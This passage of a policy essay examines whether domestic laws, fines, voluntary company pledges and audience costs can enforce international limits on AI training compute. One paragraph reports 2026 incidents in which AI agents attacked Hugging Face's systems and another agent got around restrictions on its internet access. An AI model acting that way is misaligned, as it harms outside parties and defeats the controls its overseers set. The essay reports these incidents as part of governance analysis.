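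The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. At MIRI's rough estimate of $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $100 million, so the fine would add only 1% to the cost of a forbidden run. A penalty on the European scale would be more serious, since a company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion. But California set its fine to make companies publish and report, and it might well set a much larger one for a training ban. A rich company would also find it harder to treat prison sentences for executives as a business expense.

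Existing thresholds are well above the ceilings in most treaty proposals. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, list proposals that begin regulation or supervision at 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The MIRI ceiling of 10^24 is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. A government could not carry out such an agreement with these laws alone, but it could reuse parts of them, such as their definitions of training compute and the offices that receive developers' reports. The European law also lets officials revise its threshold, and a treaty would need a similar provision for its ceiling.

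American compute rules have not been very durable. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on his first day back in office. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, also used the 10^26 threshold and would have imposed stricter duties than SB 53, but the governor vetoed it. Congress could override the surviving state laws with a weaker federal one. Belfield noted that a draft AI law in China also used a compute threshold.

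### Promises without a law

AI companies have made safety promises that no court would enforce, and these give some idea of how well reputation makes companies keep their promises without law. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, in February 2026, and would no longer necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

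Critics objected to the change, but it is hard to identify any business Anthropic lost over it, and its revenue grew very quickly during 2026. One reason may be that its customers were buying a model rather than a promise to the public. Another is that a customer who disapproved would have had to buy from a rival whose own promises were no easier to enforce. States would have the same problem with a compute limit, since nobody could replace the United States or China with a more trustworthy AI power.

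Anthropic changed its policy openly, so the change resembles a lawful withdrawal more than a secret breach. California's SB 53 draws a similar distinction. A large developer can be fined for ignoring its published framework, but it may change the framework, even to promise less, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within thirty days.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows how little a public promise may require. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. A company could set up all three and still train a model of any size. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It is also too recent to have a record of compliance.

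Companies did sometimes pause in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, after a group of its AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September it paused further work on its most capable models after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic's November delay came nine months after it dropped its pledge to pause.

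These pauses are weak evidence that companies keep promises to protect their reputations. OpenAI was responding to incidents that had already brought investigations and public anger, and it might have stopped without having promised anything. Anthropic had already made it easier for itself to continue before it paused. Both companies also chose how long to wait, and a few weeks' delay is a small sacrifice compared with years under a fixed ceiling. The pauses do suggest that fear of an accident can restrain a developer for a while. A law would be most useful once that fear had faded or a competitor had begun to catch up.

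### Could the law restrain the government?

A government would find it harder to break a compute limit if its own law also prohibited the training. It would have to persuade officials, engineers and electricity suppliers to take part in something illegal, or find an exemption. Some would refuse, and others might report it.

Even a small change in people's willingness to report could matter for a large project. Suppose 500 people know about a secret run, and each has a 0.05% chance of disclosing it within a year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

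1 − 0.9995^500 ≈ 22%

If a law that protects and rewards whistleblowers doubles each person's chance of disclosing a breakout to 0.1%, the total chance of discovery rises to 39%. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of discovery within a year is enough to deter a breakout if the rival would then resume the race. These figures are invented, and a real project would choose staff for their loyalty and watch them closely. A disclosure would also have to reach the rival government, and secrecy laws often punish people for passing information to a rival state.

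Legislatures can refuse money for a forbidden project and investigate it afterwards. In 1984 the US Congress barred American intelligence agencies from spending money to support the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. Members of President Reagan's National Security Council staff secretly kept supporting them, partly with the proceeds of arms sales to Iran. After the operation became public in November 1986, Reagan's approval rating fell from 67% to 46% within a month in one national poll. Prosecutors obtained several convictions, but courts overturned the two most prominent ones, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six other officials in 1992.

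The ban therefore failed to stop the operation but made its discovery much more damaging. It also pushed the work onto a small group that had to raise its own money. A few officials can secretly ship weapons, but they would struggle to hide the purchase of thousands of chips and the electricity to run them. So a funding ban might restrain a secret AI project better than it restrained aid to the Contras, unless the project was already funded from a secret defence budget.

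#### The price a leader pays at home

In political science, an audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public commitment. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) used the idea to explain why a leader's threats might be credible. A leader who publicly threatens war and then backs down looks weak or incompetent to voters, so he has a reason to avoid threats he does not mean. By the same reasoning, a president who had publicly praised a compute limit and signed it into law would suffer politically for violating it.

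This could partly answer Brewster's objection that governments do not care enough about a reputation their successors will inherit. Foreign distrust may do most of its damage years later, but voters can punish the leader who broke the promise at the next election. Suppose, in Gan's example, that a discovered breakout would bring a reputational loss of 0.5 abroad and no other response from the rival. With a 32% chance of discovery, the leader's domestic loss would have to be worth at least

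0.7 / 0.32 − 0.5 ≈ 1.7

That is slightly more than the 1.5 each country gains from the agreement, but the comparison is rough because a leader bears the 1.7 and a country gains the 1.5. A leader who cares more about staying in power than about the national interest might be easier to deter than a selfless one, though he might also value the glory of winning the race.

Experiments support the basic idea. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, gave Americans short accounts of a foreign crisis and found that they disapproved more of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who had stayed out. Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, found that people were more forgiving if the president said that new information had changed his mind. A president could always use this excuse to abandon a compute limit, by claiming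 that secret intelligence showed that China was cheating.

Voters also may not punish inconsistency itself. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) examined historical crises and concluded that leaders usually avoid clear commitments, and that the public cares more about a policy's substance than about whether it matches earlier words. Many Americans might welcome a breach that put their country ahead of China. Reagan lost support in 1986 partly because people disliked selling arms to Iran, regardless of whether it was legal.

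### Exemptions and unequal audiences

Domestic law is weakest against the government's own secret programmes. The American act that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, published on govinfo, lets the president refuse any inspection that he decides may threaten national security. He may also object to an individual inspector, and no court can review that objection. If a company resists an inspection, a judge must promptly issue a warrant once the government supplies the necessary affidavit. So the courts can help inspectors enter a private plant when the government wants them there, but the act does not help inspectors whom the president wants to keep out.

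If Congress copied these terms for a compute limit, OpenAI might have to open its data centres while the Pentagon kept its own closed. China would then have little reason to believe the limit applied to the American military, and could claim a similar exemption. The EU's AI Act also excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. Such exemptions are understandable in a law on product safety, but in a compute limit they could cover most of what the other side feared.

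The Biological Weapons Convention also requires its members to prohibit forbidden work within their territory. CBW Events, which follows negotiations on chemical and biological weapons, describes a treaty without effective implementation as "essentially just a declaration of intent". That is true of private laboratories, but the Soviet state ran its programme itself, and Soviet prosecutors would not have charged the state. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that its air force had used chemical weapons in 2017 and 2018. A criminal law can deter a company that fears prosecution, but it is a much weaker deterrent to a government that directs the prosecutors.

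Repealing a limit is less dangerous than secretly breaking it because repeal usually happens in public. To end a training ban, Congress would have to introduce and pass a bill, so China would probably learn of the plan weeks or months before a company could lawfully start a larger run. This delay would work somewhat like a treaty's notice period, though legislatures can act within days in an emergency. China's leadership could amend a regulation quickly or tell officials to stop enforcing it, and foreign governments might not find out for some time.

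Audience costs would also differ between the two countries. American journalists can publish evidence of a secret government project and opposition politicians can use it, though the opposition's supporters may be the only people who mind. Chinese journalists and courts are not independent of the Party. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argues that some authoritarian leaders still face punishment from other members of the ruling elite, who can remove a leader they consider incompetent. Such punishment is less likely where one person controls the appointments and security services that everyone else depends on. Xi has held power since 2012 and abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, so he probably has less to fear from his colleagues than his recent predecessors did.

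Chinese leaders do sometimes worry about public opinion. In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, Weiss (2013) compares two crises between China and the United States. The Chinese government allowed large protests in 1999, after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but prevented them in 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane. Allowing protests made it more dangerous for the government to back down, which showed that it was serious. But a nationalist crowd would be much more likely to punish Chinese leaders for accepting American limits on AI than for secretly exceeding them.

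A limit that relied on domestic law would therefore probably restrain Washington more than Beijing. American negotiators would have good reason to demand inspections of Chinese state laboratories, whatever laws China had passed. Chinese negotiators would have reason to demand inspections in return, because a future president, acting alone, could withdraw from the treaty and might decide not to enforce the statute that remained.
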